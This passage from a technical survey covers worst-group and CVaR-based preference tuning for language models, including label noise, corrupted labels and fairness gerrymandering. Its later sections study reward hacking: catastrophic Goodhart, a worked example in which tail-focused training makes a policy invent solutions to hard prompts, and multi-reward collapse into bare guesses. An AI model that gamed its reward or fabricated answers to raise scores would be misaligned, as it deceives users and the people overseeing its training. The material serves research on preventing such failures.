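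The median has a more serious drawback for worst-group training. If 80% of labellers agree on whether a feature is good or bad, the median matches their judgement, whatever the other 20% want. The method protects the average by removing the influence that a worst-group objective gives to minorities.

Other proposals limit what annotators can misreport, or give them different incentives. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that if annotators can misreport only which response they prefer, and not how strongly, RLHF converges to a strategyproof rule that votes on each issue separately. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) seeks a weighting scheme that gives honest workers more influence or payment over time than dishonest ones.

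### Groups whose labels are mostly noise

Honest annotators can also mislead a worst-group objective if their choices are inconsistent. Suppose that a group's annotators choose the same response with probability $p$ on every comparison. Even a model that predicts this probability perfectly has an average logistic loss of

$$-p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

The irreducible loss is 0.325 for 90% agreement, 0.611 for 70% and 0.693 for coin flips. No amount of training can lower it on new data.

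Suppose a worst-group method such as GR-DPO trains on two groups, one with coin-flip labels and a loss of 0.693, the other with 90% agreement and a loss of 0.60. The first group's weight grows because its loss is higher. With a step size of 0.1 and constant losses, the ratio of its weight to the second group's grows by about 0.9% per step and reaches about 100 to 1 after 500 steps. The second group's loss could still fall to 0.325, but by then the policy has almost stopped learning from that group's comparisons. The second group regains weight only if its loss rises above 0.693.

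Methods with separate reward models can fail in a similar way. A reward model fitted to random preference labels gives every response roughly the same reward. If that reward is lower than the other groups' rewards, MaxMin-RLHF keeps selecting a group whose reward no policy can raise much.

A group's labels may be random if the group keeps a high weight during training while its loss on held-out comparisons stays near 0.693, the loss from giving both responses equal probability. Training loss is less informative because the model may memorise random labels. To investigate further, a developer can train a copy of the model on that group alone. If the held-out loss falls, the original training probably neglected the group. If it doesn't, the labels may be noise, or the group may have too little data.

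The usual remedy is to measure each group's loss against the best it could achieve. Let $L_g(\pi)$ be group $g$'s loss under policy $\pi$. The objective becomes

$$\min_\pi \max_g \Big[L_g(\pi) - \min_{\pi'} L_g(\pi')\Big]$$

The difference in brackets is the group's excess loss, or regret. Agarwal and Zhang (2022) studied this approach in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, because ordinary robust training can focus on groups whose data is simply noisier. Here is how it changes the choice between two policies:

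| | Coin-flip group | 90%-agreement group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy C, loss | 0.693 | 0.600 | 0.693 |
| Policy D, loss | 0.700 | 0.350 | 0.700 |
| Policy C, excess loss | 0 | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| Policy D, excess loss | 0.007 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Group DRO selects C because C's highest loss is slightly lower. Minimax regret selects D, which is much better for the second group and hardly worse for the first.

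The best achievable loss is hard to estimate. Training a separate model for each group takes extra runs, and the result is unreliable for a small group. If that group's model does badly on held-out data because it had too few examples, the developer will overestimate the irreducible loss and neglect the group.

Another option is to have two annotators from the group label the same comparisons. If $p$ is the same on every comparison, they agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, so an agreement rate of 82% implies $p = 0.9$ and an irreducible loss of 0.325. When some comparisons are harder than others, this calculation overestimates the irreducible loss.

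Excess loss can also hide real problems. If half of a group strongly prefers one answer and the other half another, the pooled labels look random even though every member has a clear preference. The objective then gives the group little weight, although splitting the group would be better.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that inconsistent answers in two RLHF datasets were biased in particular directions. Filtering out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifted mean ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. A model can learn a consistent bias, so a group's loss may be well below 0.693, the expected loss on coin-flip labels, even though its labels don't reflect what people want. Filtering could also discard real preferences, since annotators who work in a second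 language might be less consistent.

### Corrupted labels and the tail

Some labels are wrong because an annotator misclicked, misread the responses or deliberately reversed the choice. As the policy learns the correct choices, its loss on these wrong labels rises, so they are likely to end up in the tail, where CVaR can multiply their weight by up to $1/\alpha$.

For example, suppose the policy favours the truly better response by a margin of 3 on every comparison. Its loss is 0.05 when the label is right and 3.05 when it is wrong. If 2% of labels are wrong, the mislabelled comparisons get 40% of the weight in CVaR at the 5% level, and if 5% are wrong, they get all of it.

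Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, analyse this amplification in an online setting. In each of $K$ rounds, the learner produces an outcome and receives one comparison between it and a fixed reference. An adversary sees the true label and may reverse it, up to $C$ times in total. Regret here is the total shortfall in CVaR compared with using the best policy in every round. For a reward that is linear in $d$ features, they prove an upper bound of

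$$\widetilde{O}\left(\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha}} + \frac{dC}{\kappa\alpha}\right)$$

where $\kappa$ is a lower limit on how sharply preferences respond to reward, and $\widetilde{O}$ leaves out constants and logarithms. The first term is the cost of learning from clean labels and the second is the cost of corruption. Lowering $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.05 multiplies the clean term by about 4.5 and the corruption term by 20. The clean term grows more slowly because CVaR's weights average 1 and can't all be at the maximum.

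Ignoring constants, corruption dominates the upper bound once the number of reversed labels, $C$, exceeds $\sqrt{K\alpha}$, where $K$ is the number of rounds. With 6,000 rounds and $\alpha = 0.05$, that threshold is only about 17 labels. The actual damage may be smaller than the bound.

Their remedy gives a comparison less weight when the learner is very uncertain about the features being compared, because a false label could then do the most damage. It sets the weight before the label arrives, so the adversary can't use the label to change it. They tested the method on a small synthetic problem with nine possible strategies and four outcomes. With 20 reversed labels, 6,000 rounds and $\alpha = 0.2$, average regret ranged from 2,603 to 2,700 under four kinds of attack, compared with 5,367 to 5,505 for an otherwise similar method without these weights.

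A third method, which ignored corruption, sometimes had lower regret than the protected ones, so protection can reduce performance in the short run. But the third method's confidence set often failed to contain the true reward when many labels were wrong, and never contained it when 80 labels were reversed. The experiment didn't involve a language model, and the protected method must be given an upper limit on the number of reversed labels.

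### Dr. DPO and DORO

Several methods guard against wrong labels by changing how much each comparison counts. The term "distributionally robust" can be misleading here, because some methods described this way give high-loss comparisons more weight and others give them less.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, introduced Distributionally Robustifying DPO (Dr. DPO) and describe it as optimising against worst-case pairs. If $\ell_i$ is the DPO loss on comparison $i$, the method gives that comparison a weight proportional to

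$$e^{-\ell_i/\beta'}$$

where $\beta'$ is a positive setting. The weight therefore falls as the loss rises. KLDPO from the previous section uses the same formula with a plus sign and does the opposite. The loss that Dr. DPO minimises equals

$$\min_Q\; \Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] + \beta'\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)\Big\}$$

where $P$ is the training data and $Q$ a reweighted version of it. This is a best case over distributions, because $Q$ is chosen to make the loss low.

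At the default setting, $\beta' = 1$, the weight is proportional to the probability that the policy assigns to the recorded choice. In the paper's toy example, a correct comparison has a loss of 0.1 and a reversed one has a loss of 1.0. With $\beta' = 0.1$, the correct comparison gets a weight of about 2.0 and the reversed one gets about 0.0, so the reversed one has almost no effect.

The team trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues after randomly reversing some of the labels. The table shows how often each policy's implied rewards ranked test pairs correctly:

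| Labels reversed | DPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.6% | 66.2% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 65.4% |
| 20% | 61.3% | 64.2% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 62.7% |
| 40% | 55.2% | 58.8% |

Dr. DPO did better at every noise level, including on the original labels. Wu and colleagues take the gain on the original labels as a sign that the dataset already contains errors, and note that another method improved on it by assuming that 10% of labels were wrong. If about 10% of labels are wrong, CVaR at the 5% level could eventually train only on errors.

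GPT-4's judgments are harder to interpret. Dr. DPO beat the dataset's preferred responses 56.7% of the time after training on the original labels, but 61.7% after training with 40% of labels reversed. Extra label errors shouldn't make a policy better, so these win rates may be very noisy.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) tried to focus on high losses while excluding the errors. They found that ordinary robust training was unstable on large datasets because it was sensitive to outliers. Their method, *DORO* (distributional and outlier robust optimisation), discards the fraction $\varepsilon$ of examples with the highest losses, then applies CVaR or a similar objective to the rest. They report that DORO performs better and is more stable than ordinary robust training.

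### Why guarding against errors can remove a neglected group

Neglected groups have high losses too. Suppose that a dataset has 95 ordinary comparisons with a loss of 0.2, three from a neglected group with a loss of 2 and two with wrong labels and a loss of 3. The methods divide the training weight as follows:

| Method | Ordinary | Neglected group | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 95% | 3% | 2% |
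| CVaR, $\alpha = 0.05$ | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| KLDPO, $\tau = 1$ | 65% | 12% | 23% |
| Dr. DPO, $\beta' = 1$ | 99.4% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| DORO, worst 2% discarded | 39% | 61% | 0% |
| DORO, worst 5% discarded | 100% | 0% | 0% |

CVaR and KLDPO give more weight to both the neglected group and the wrong labels, while Dr. DPO gives less weight to both. DORO separates them only if $\varepsilon$ matches the error rate and the wrong labels have the highest losses. If the neglected group had the highest losses instead, discarding the worst 2% would remove two of its three comparisons and leave both wrong labels in the tail.

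A minority with unusual preferences produces high losses in a consistent pattern. A method that treats those losses as errors could improve average accuracy while making the policy worse for the minority. The tests of Dr. DPO couldn't reveal this problem, because they used randomly reversed labels and measured accuracy over all comparisons.

Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, protect against errors without discarding comparisons. Their data consists of rankings of several responses to each prompt. The ordinary listwise loss treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best response from the whole list, then the best of those remaining, and so on. The robust loss is

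$$(1-\rho)\,\ell(\text{recorded ranking}) + \rho\,\max_{\text{rankings}} \ell$$

The ranking with the highest loss is always the reverse of the policy's own, so the algorithm finds it by sorting the scores.

With only two responses, the extra term penalises overconfidence when the policy agrees with the recorded label. At $\rho = 0.05$, the best margin is then $\log(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.9$ instead of growing without limit. When the policy disagrees with the label, the recorded ranking is already the worst case, so the loss is unchanged. High-loss comparisons therefore keep their full influence, whether they come from a neglected group or from wrong labels.

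The team trained two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback, which has four responses per prompt. They corrupted 40% or 100% of the training rankings, either by swapping two nearly tied responses or by moving a worse response to the top. The table shows the agreement with clean test rankings, measured by Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones:

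| 8-billion-parameter model | Ordinary listwise | Robust, $\rho = 0.05$ | Robust, $\rho = 0.10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean labels | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| Near ties swapped, 40% | 0.348 | 0.356 | 0.333 |
| Near ties swapped, 100% | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| Wrong response on top, 40% | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| Wrong response on top, 100% | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

Across both models, $\rho = 0.05$ beat the ordinary listwise loss in all eight corrupted settings, while $\rho = 0.10$ did so in only one. Six of the eight improvements were smaller than 0.02, so the benefit is convincing mainly for severe corruption. The useful range of $\rho$ also seems narrow.

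In the same experiments, KLDPO scored below DPO on both models when every training ranking had a wrong response on top. It often did better than DPO when the corruption was milder, so emphasising high losses isn't always harmful.

A developer cannot tell a labelling error from a neglected preference by loss alone, but can ask other annotators from the same group to relabel a sample of the highest-loss comparisons. If they usually reverse the original choices, the tail contains mostly errors and discarding some of it is reasonable. If they confirm the choices, the policy is failing the group and the comparisons should keep their weight. Relabelling the tail costs much less than relabelling everything, since the worst 5% of 20,000 comparisons is only 1,000.

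### Failures that the listed groups hide

Even with honest, accurate labels, a worst-group objective protects only the groups on its list. Suppose that a developer lists four groups: younger users, older users, English speakers and Spanish speakers. Each combination of age and language contains a quarter of all users, and every user starts with an average reward of 5. The table shows how the mean rewards change in training:

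| | English speakers | Spanish speakers | Both languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger users | 5 → 9 | 5 → 3 | 5 → 6 |
| Older users | 5 → 3 | 5 → 9 | 5 → 6 |
| All ages | 5 → 6 | 5 → 6 | 5 → 6 |

Every listed group improves from 5 to 6, so the change counts as a success under the worst-group objective. But half of all users, the younger Spanish speakers and the older English speakers, fall from 5 to 3. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) call this pattern "fairness gerrymandering" in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, after drawing electoral districts to favour one party.

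Pooled CVaR can reveal losses that the worst listed group's mean misses. If each user's reward equals the mean for their combination of age and language, CVaR at the 5% level falls from 5 to 3 while the worst listed group's mean rises. CVaR doesn't identify the users whose rewards fell, but the disagreement between the two measures gives the developer a reason to check for differences within the groups.

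Listing every combination of attributes soon becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 combinations, so 10,000 comparisons would provide about ten for each. Even if the policy performed equally well on every combination, chance alone would make the worst one look about one standard deviation below the average. A worst-group objective would then focus training on a group whose low score was due to chance.

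Kearns and colleagues instead set up a game between a learner and an auditor. The auditor looks for the group that the current model treats most unfairly, searching a large family of groups, such as all those that a simple formula can define from the recorded attributes. The learner adjusts to that group, and the process repeats. They weight each fairness violation by the group's size, so a few unlucky examples can't dominate. They prove that the search is computationally hard in the worst case, although practical approximations can find violations.

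Like any worst-group method, this approach is vulnerable to errors in the reward model's predictions about groups. Suppose a reward model predicts that 70% of users in every combination of age and language will prefer a certain answer. In fact, 90% of younger English speakers and older Spanish speakers prefer it, but only 50% of younger Spanish speakers and older English speakers do. If the four combinations are equal in size, the prediction is correct for each of the four listed groups (younger users, older users, English speakers and Spanish speakers) but wrong by 20 percentage points for every combination.

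*Multicalibration* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2018) offers a way to correct such errors. A predictor is multicalibrated if, within every group $G$ in a large family and at every predicted value $v$, the average outcome is close to the prediction:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid f(X) = v,\; X \in G\big] \approx v$$

For preference tuning, $Y$ could be 1 if the annotator chose a particular response and 0 otherwise, while $X$ would include the prompt, the two responses and the annotator's attributes. The algorithm finds a group and a predicted value at which the average error is too large, shifts those predictions by the error, and repeats. If the affected cases make up a share $s$ of the data and their average error is $\delta$, each shift reduces the mean squared error by $s\delta^2$. The mean squared error starts at 1 or less, so correcting errors of at least 0.1 on at least 1% of the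 data takes at most 10,000 shifts.

Multicalibration makes the scores more accurate but doesn't itself make the policy serve anyone better, so the developer still needs a worst-group or tail objective to act on the corrected scores. The correction also reproduces any exaggeration or consistent bias in a group's labels. Because it is based on the responses in the calibration data, it may become less accurate once training moves the policy toward different responses.

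It also can't help a group that the recorded attributes don't distinguish. If nobody records whether users have a disability, for example, no search over attributes can find all the failures that affect disabled users. CVaR's bound on group means still covers them if they make up at least a share $\alpha$ of outcomes, but the bound applies only to the reward model's scores.

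## Whether reward hacking moves into the tail

Training can exploit errors in the reward model, so the proxy scores of a tail or a group can rise while its users get worse answers. Compared with optimizing the average score, optimizing CVaR weakens the incentive to seek extremely high scores but strengthens the incentive to raise the lowest scores by any means, including deception.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

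The KL penalty is supposed to stop a policy from exploiting a flawed reward model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that it can fail when the reward model occasionally gives enormous scores by mistake. The proxy reward is $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $t$, and light-tailed otherwise.

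Their first theorem says that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, its mean can be made as large as one likes while the KL divergence stays as small as one likes. Suppose that the chance of a reward above $t$ is $1/t^2$, so a reward above a million has a chance of $10^{-12}$. A policy raises this chance to 0.0001 and makes all other responses slightly less likely, in equal proportion. The KL divergence is then

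$$0.0001 \log\frac{10^{-4}}{10^{-12}} + 0.9999 \log 0.9999 \approx 0.0017 \text{ nats}$$

where a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. The mean reward rises by about 100 even if every boosted response scores only a million. With a threshold of a billion, a gain of 100 costs only about 0.0000024 nats.

The true reward hardly changes, because 99.99% of responses come from nearly the same distribution as before. Kwa and colleagues call a huge proxy reward with no real improvement "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. No KL coefficient $\beta$ prevents it, since the proxy reward can grow without limit while the KL penalty shrinks toward zero.

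The same trick requires a large KL divergence when the reward has a light tail. If the chance of a reward above $t$ were $e^{-t}$, moving 0.0001 of the probability above a million would take about 100 nats, and any method of raising the mean by 100 would take at least about 95.

The theorem applies to language models because a policy with suitable token probabilities can produce any distribution over finished texts. It holds regardless of how the error relates to the true reward. But it shows only that such policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues say training may find other high-scoring policies instead.

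Their reassuring results assume that the error and the true reward are independent. Under that assumption, if both are light-tailed and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes the true reward grow without limit. They find a similar contrast when they replace the KL penalty with a rule that keeps only responses whose proxy reward is above a threshold. As the threshold rises, the expected true reward eventually returns to its starting level if the errors are independent and heavy-tailed, but keeps rising if they are independent and their tails are light enough.

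Independence probably fails in practice. They show in a footnote that it can't be replaced by assuming only that the error averages zero at every level of true reward. In their example, the true reward is standard normal, and the reward model makes errors only when the true reward is between −1 and 1. Extremely high scores then come almost entirely from errors on mediocre responses. The true reward stops growing whether its limit is 0, as the footnote says, or 1, as the stated distributions imply.

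### Tests on real reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the rewards from two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's rewards looked roughly normal on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, as did the Pythia model's rewards on random tokens. Starling's rewards on 30,000 random sequences were harder to classify.

Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so the team also used optimisation to search for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The highest-scoring sequence it found was so improbable that using it for 1% of responses would add about 13 nats of KL divergence, while raising the mean reward by less than 0.03.

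These tests suggest that the two reward models don't offer extremely high rewards that are easy to reach. However, the search may have missed a sequence, and the tests measured the reward instead of its error. They also don't explain ordinary reward hacking, in which other researchers have seen the true reward fall during optimisation. Kwa and colleagues attribute this fall to dependence between the error and the true reward, so that features which wrongly raise the reward model's score also make responses worse. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) focuses on estimation methods that remain reliable when rewards are heavy-tailed.

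### Why CVaR ignores jackpots

Lower-tail CVaR barely increases with rare, extremely high scores. At $\alpha = 0.05$, a response that scores a million counts the same as one at the 5% quantile. Moving 0.0001 of the probability to responses that score a million therefore adds about 100 to the mean but leaves CVaR almost unchanged.

Clipping rewards at a maximum would also prevent a policy from gaining much through rare, extremely high scores. CVaR has the advantage of leaving very low scores intact, so severe harms keep their weight if the reward model recognises them. But CVaR also ignores dangerous answers that score above the threshold.

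Other objectives from earlier sections are less protected against jackpots. An objective that is half mean and half CVaR counts half of the gain from jackpots, or 50 points. Worst-group objectives count all of it because they average rewards within each group. If the worst group has 1% of prompts, boosting jackpots only there would raise its mean by 100 points, with an overall KL divergence of about 0.000017 nats.

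### When deception raises the lowest scores

In an invented example of the opposite problem, a test set has 100 equally common prompts, five of which are hard. The policy's answers to the ordinary prompts have a proxy reward of 1. On a hard prompt, an honest answer admits uncertainty and has a proxy and true reward of 0.2. A deceptive answer invents a solution and has a proxy reward of 0.9 but a true reward of −5.

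Suppose the KL coefficient $\beta$ is 0.5 and the reference model gives the deceptive answer 1.8% of the time. A policy that always gives this answer then has a KL penalty of $0.5 \times \log(1/0.018) \approx 2$ on each hard prompt, while the penalty for a policy that is always honest is close to zero.

Under the average-reward objective, deception raises the average reward by 0.7 but adds a KL penalty of 2, so the honest policy scores higher. CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$ averages only the responses to the five hard prompts, which multiplies the gain by 20, to 14. If developers subtract the ordinary KL penalty outside the risk measure, the penalty is still 2, so the deceptive policy scores higher.

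Training raises the proxy's CVaR from 0.2 to 0.9 but lowers the true average reward on the hard prompts from 0.2 to −5. Across all 100 prompts, the average true reward falls from 0.96 to 0.70, assuming the ordinary answers' true rewards match their proxy scores.

This result depends on the KL penalty for deception. If the penalty were below 0.7, the average-reward objective would also favour deception, and if it were above 14, neither objective would. CVaR creates a new incentive to deceive only between those values.

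If the ordinary answers scored 0.8 instead of 1, deceptive answers at 0.9 would leave the tail. Training would then concentrate on other responses and get no signal from the deceptive ones. Errors in the estimated reward can change which outcomes form the tail as well as how policies rank, as Ni and Lai point out for corrupted labels.

### Putting the KL penalty inside or outside CVaR

Developers can subtract the KL penalty after computing CVaR, or subtract each response's charge from its reward first and then take CVaR of the result:

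$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(r) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\!\left(r - \beta \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right)$$

In the second version, CVaR multiplies the gain and the charge on the hard prompts by 20 alike. The table also shows the best policy under each objective when it can mix honest and deceptive answers:

| Objective | Gain per hard prompt | Charge per hard prompt | Deceptive share at the optimum |
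|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.7 | 2 | 7% |
| CVaR, penalty outside | 14 | 2 | almost 100% |
| CVaR, penalty inside | 14 | 40 | 7% |

With the penalty outside, the policy behaves on the hard prompts as though $\beta$ were 20 times smaller, which makes existing errors in the reward model more dangerous. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for the average-reward objective, the gap between training on the proxy and on the true reward grows with the reward error and with the inverse of the KL coefficient.

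The hard prompts may also have the least data to support such large changes. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studies how far a policy should move, given $M$ human comparisons. In its model, a fraction $p$ of possible responses is relevant to each prompt, and the KL divergence should be about $\log(pM)$ nats. With 300,000 comparisons, that is 8.0 nats if $p$ is 1% and 3.4 nats if it is 0.01%. The model uses the same $p$ for every prompt, so applying it to rare prompts is an extrapolation, but it suggests that they need a tighter limit, while an outside penalty effectively loosens it.

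Putting the KL penalty inside CVaR creates a different gap. In the gradient that Liu and colleagues derive for this version, the KL term acts only on responses below the threshold. In the example, an ordinary answer scores 1 and the tail begins at 0.2, so the answer's penalty could rise to 0.8 without changing CVaR. That would let the policy make the answer about five times as likely as it is under the reference model.

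Neither reward nor penalty then applies to the ordinary answers. They could still drift, because training on the tail changes the network weights that produce both kinds of answer. RA-RLHF has a similar gap, because it measures KL divergence only on the low-scoring responses it keeps.

A developer could instead keep the penalty outside and divide $\beta$ by $\alpha$. Deception then gains 14 but incurs a penalty of 40, and the penalty covers every response. But ordinary answers also face a penalty 20 times stronger than before, which may prevent useful improvements.

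The result also depends on which tail is used. If developers computed CVaR separately for each prompt and then averaged, hard prompts would keep their ordinary weight, so the honest policy would win even with the penalty outside the CVaR. The problem would return on a prompt where 5% of answers are honest and score 0.2 while the rest score 1. Replacing those honest answers with deceptive ones would again gain 14 for every 2 the penalty subtracts.

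### Taking the minimum over several reward models

In the example, the incentive to deceive comes from one mistaken score of 0.9. A second reward model might give the deceptive answer only 0.1, and training on the lower of the two scores would then remove that incentive. Taking the minimum is also a worst-case objective, but the worst case is over reward estimates instead of prompts or people.

The benefit depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. If five models each had an independent 30% chance of overrating a response, all five would overrate it only 0.24% of the time. If their errors were identical, the figure would be 30%, and the extra models would add nothing.

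Reward models often learn from similar data, so they share errors. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of responses, one good and one altered to exploit a reward model. The models' average accuracy ranged from 67.5% to 84.1%, but every model did poorly on at least one kind of exploit. On hedge stripping, one model preferred the good response in only 21.4% of pairs and another in 40%.

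If those two models failed independently, both would be wrong on about 47% of the pairs. With the least possible overlap between their errors, both would still be wrong on 38.6%. When both are wrong, neither scores the good response higher, so the minimum of their scores is no higher for it either.

Averaging has the same limitation. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, under assumptions they call mild, training on the average of $n$ reward models approaches the ideal result at a rate of $n^{-1/2}$. That rate is consistent with errors that cancel out when averaged. But if every model overrates confident answers by 0.5, so does their average, however large $n$ is. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier experiments as showing that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because the models share systematic errors.

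### Pessimism about unfamiliar responses

Another approach lowers the scores of responses on which the reward model may be unreliable. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) applies it to best-of-$N$ sampling, in which a language model writes $N$ responses and a reward model picks one. As $N$ grows, the reward model has more chances to pick a bad response with an inflated score.

Their method trains a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. Its error tends to be larger on unfamiliar responses, so the method subtracts a multiple of that error from the reward. They tested it with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on three reasoning datasets, using the share of correct answers as the true reward:

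| Share correct at $N = 512$ | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BBH-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model minus penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

The penalty clearly reduced reward hacking. On GSM8K, the reward model alone reached 79.3% at a smaller $N$ before falling to 71.5%. But on the other two datasets, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical response worked best, so much of the benefit there seems to come from avoiding a bad reward model rather than using it more carefully. The penalty itself still carried over quite well to new tasks, even though the second network was trained only on GSM8K prompts.

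These results concern choosing among finished responses. A policy trained against the adjusted score could learn to produce falsehoods that look familiar and so escape the penalty. In the hard-prompt example, the penalty would help only if it lowered the deceptive answer's score by more than the honest answer's, and honest answers to unusual questions may look unfamiliar too.

### RVPO and the weakest criterion

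A developer may also have several rewards for different qualities, such as accuracy and completeness. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, emphasise whichever criterion a response does worst on. They standardise each criterion's scores within a group of responses to the same prompt and combine the results $Z_1, \dots, Z_M$ as

$$A = -\frac{1}{k}\log\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{-kZ_j}\Big)$$

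This is close to the mean when $k$ is near zero and approaches the minimum as $k$ grows. It is the entropic risk measure applied to criteria instead of outcomes, with the KL penalty kept outside it.

The team trained Qwen2.5 models on medical questions, each with 5 to 17 criteria that GPT-4o mini judged. They then measured performance on HealthBench, a separate benchmark of 5,000 health questions. The table gives averages over five training runs, first for the best checkpoint and then for the last one:

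| Model size | Mean of criteria | RVPO | Strict minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 0.178 → 0.111 | 0.180 → 0.154 | 0.180 → 0.136 |
| 7 billion | 0.192 → 0.022 | 0.214 → 0.152 | 0.190 → 0.041 |
| 14 billion | 0.207 → 0.042 | 0.254 → 0.217 | 0.243 → 0.157 |

Every method got worse after its best checkpoint, as one would expect if training were exploiting the judge. RVPO lost much less than the mean did at all three sizes, and the strict minimum's loss was in between. This is some of the best evidence that worst-case training can slow reward hacking, because the final measure is separate from the training reward. But HealthBench reports an average, so the result doesn't show that the worst answers improved.

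The choice of $k$ also needs care. Montero and colleagues chose its schedule using the 7-billion-parameter model's HealthBench scores, then used the same schedule for the other two models, so the result at 7 billion parameters is optimistic. In single runs at that size, raising $k$ from 0.5 to 2 during training gave a final score of 0.204, while raising it from 1 to 2 gave 0.000. A simpler method, in which the judge gave one overall score, reached 0.160 over five runs at the same size, slightly above RVPO's 0.152.

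Worst-case training can also emphasise a criterion just because it is badly measured. When the team reversed the judge's verdict on one criterion at random half the time, the strict minimum gave that criterion 2.1 times an equal share of the weight, and RVPO gave it 1.2 times. The reversals had no detectable effect on HealthBench scores, but the test covered only one criterion and the smallest model.

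### Multi-reward hacking and the minimum rule

Li and colleagues show how combining two sound rewards can cause the more important one to collapse. Their main theorem uses a simple model with a primary reward for correctness and an auxiliary reward for something easier, such as brevity. Both rewards are 0 or 1. The policy can favour a short guess, which always earns the auxiliary reward and occasionally the primary one, or a serious attempt, which is more likely to be correct but not certain to be.

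Let $f(R_P, R_A)$ be the combined reward, with the primary reward first. Let $\eta$ be the chance that a response earns both rewards, which is the same for both actions. Otherwise, the guess always earns the auxiliary reward, while the attempt earns the primary one with probability $\rho$. If $f$ treats the rewards symmetrically, the guess's expected advantage is

$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,\big(f(1,0) - f(0,0)\big)$$

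This is positive whenever $\eta$ and $\rho$ are below 1 and one reward alone is better than none. By the theorem, the expected updates of group relative policy optimisation then lead the policy to guess every time, wherever training starts.

The theorem doesn't apply to the minimum rule, because that rule gives no credit for earning only one reward. The advantage above is then zero, so the rule favours neither guessing nor serious attempts.

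Li and colleagues tested the rules on mathematics problems with Qwen3 models. The brevity reward required fewer than 200 tokens. A second auxiliary reward was a deliberate flaw that paid for any negative final answer, although only about 5% of correct answers were negative. The table shows the share of held-out problems solved in at least one of four attempts:

| Training reward | Brevity, 1.7B | Brevity, 4B | Negative answer, 1.7B | Negative answer, 4B |
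|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 48.1% | 63.4% | 48.1% | 63.4% |
| Average of the two | 13.8% | 22.0% | 2.6% | 4.1% |
| Minimum of the two | 14.2% | 21.9% | 38.7% | 5.1% |
| Trust-anchored gating | 45.3% | 58.1% | 49.4% | 63.2% |

The minimum rule failed almost as badly as the average in three of the four tests. With the brevity reward, responses shrank to about nine tokens, little more than a bare guess. For the 4-billion-parameter model, 20.5% of responses were both correct and short, a share that equals the average minimum reward. Trust-anchored gating raised this to 33.2%. So the minimum rule failed partly because optimisation didn't find a policy with a higher average minimum reward, even though one existed.

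Trust-anchored gating gives credit for the auxiliary reward only if the response has earned the primary one. To choose the primary reward, the method trains briefly on each reward alone and picks the one that changes the policy least. This worked in every test, but Li and colleagues warn that a small change doesn't guarantee agreement with the true reward.

In the experiments, a program could also check correctness, which is usually not possible in preference tuning. If the primary reward instead comes from a fallible reward model for honesty, a convincing fabrication can receive both the primary and auxiliary rewards in full, even with gating.

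### How traders get around risk limits

Finance has longer experience of people optimising against risk measures. In *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, Basak and Shapiro analysed investors who maximise utility under a VaR limit. These investors often choose more exposure to risky assets than investors without a limit, and lose more when losses occur. VaR does not measure the size of losses beyond its threshold, so an investor can meet the limit by protecting against moderate losses and leaving the rarest, worst cases unprotected.

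Basak and Shapiro proposed a limit based on expected loss instead. The Basel III accord on international bank regulation later made a similar change, replacing VaR with expected shortfall, or CVaR, as the official measure of market risk (*Risk, utility and sensitivity to large losses*, 2024).

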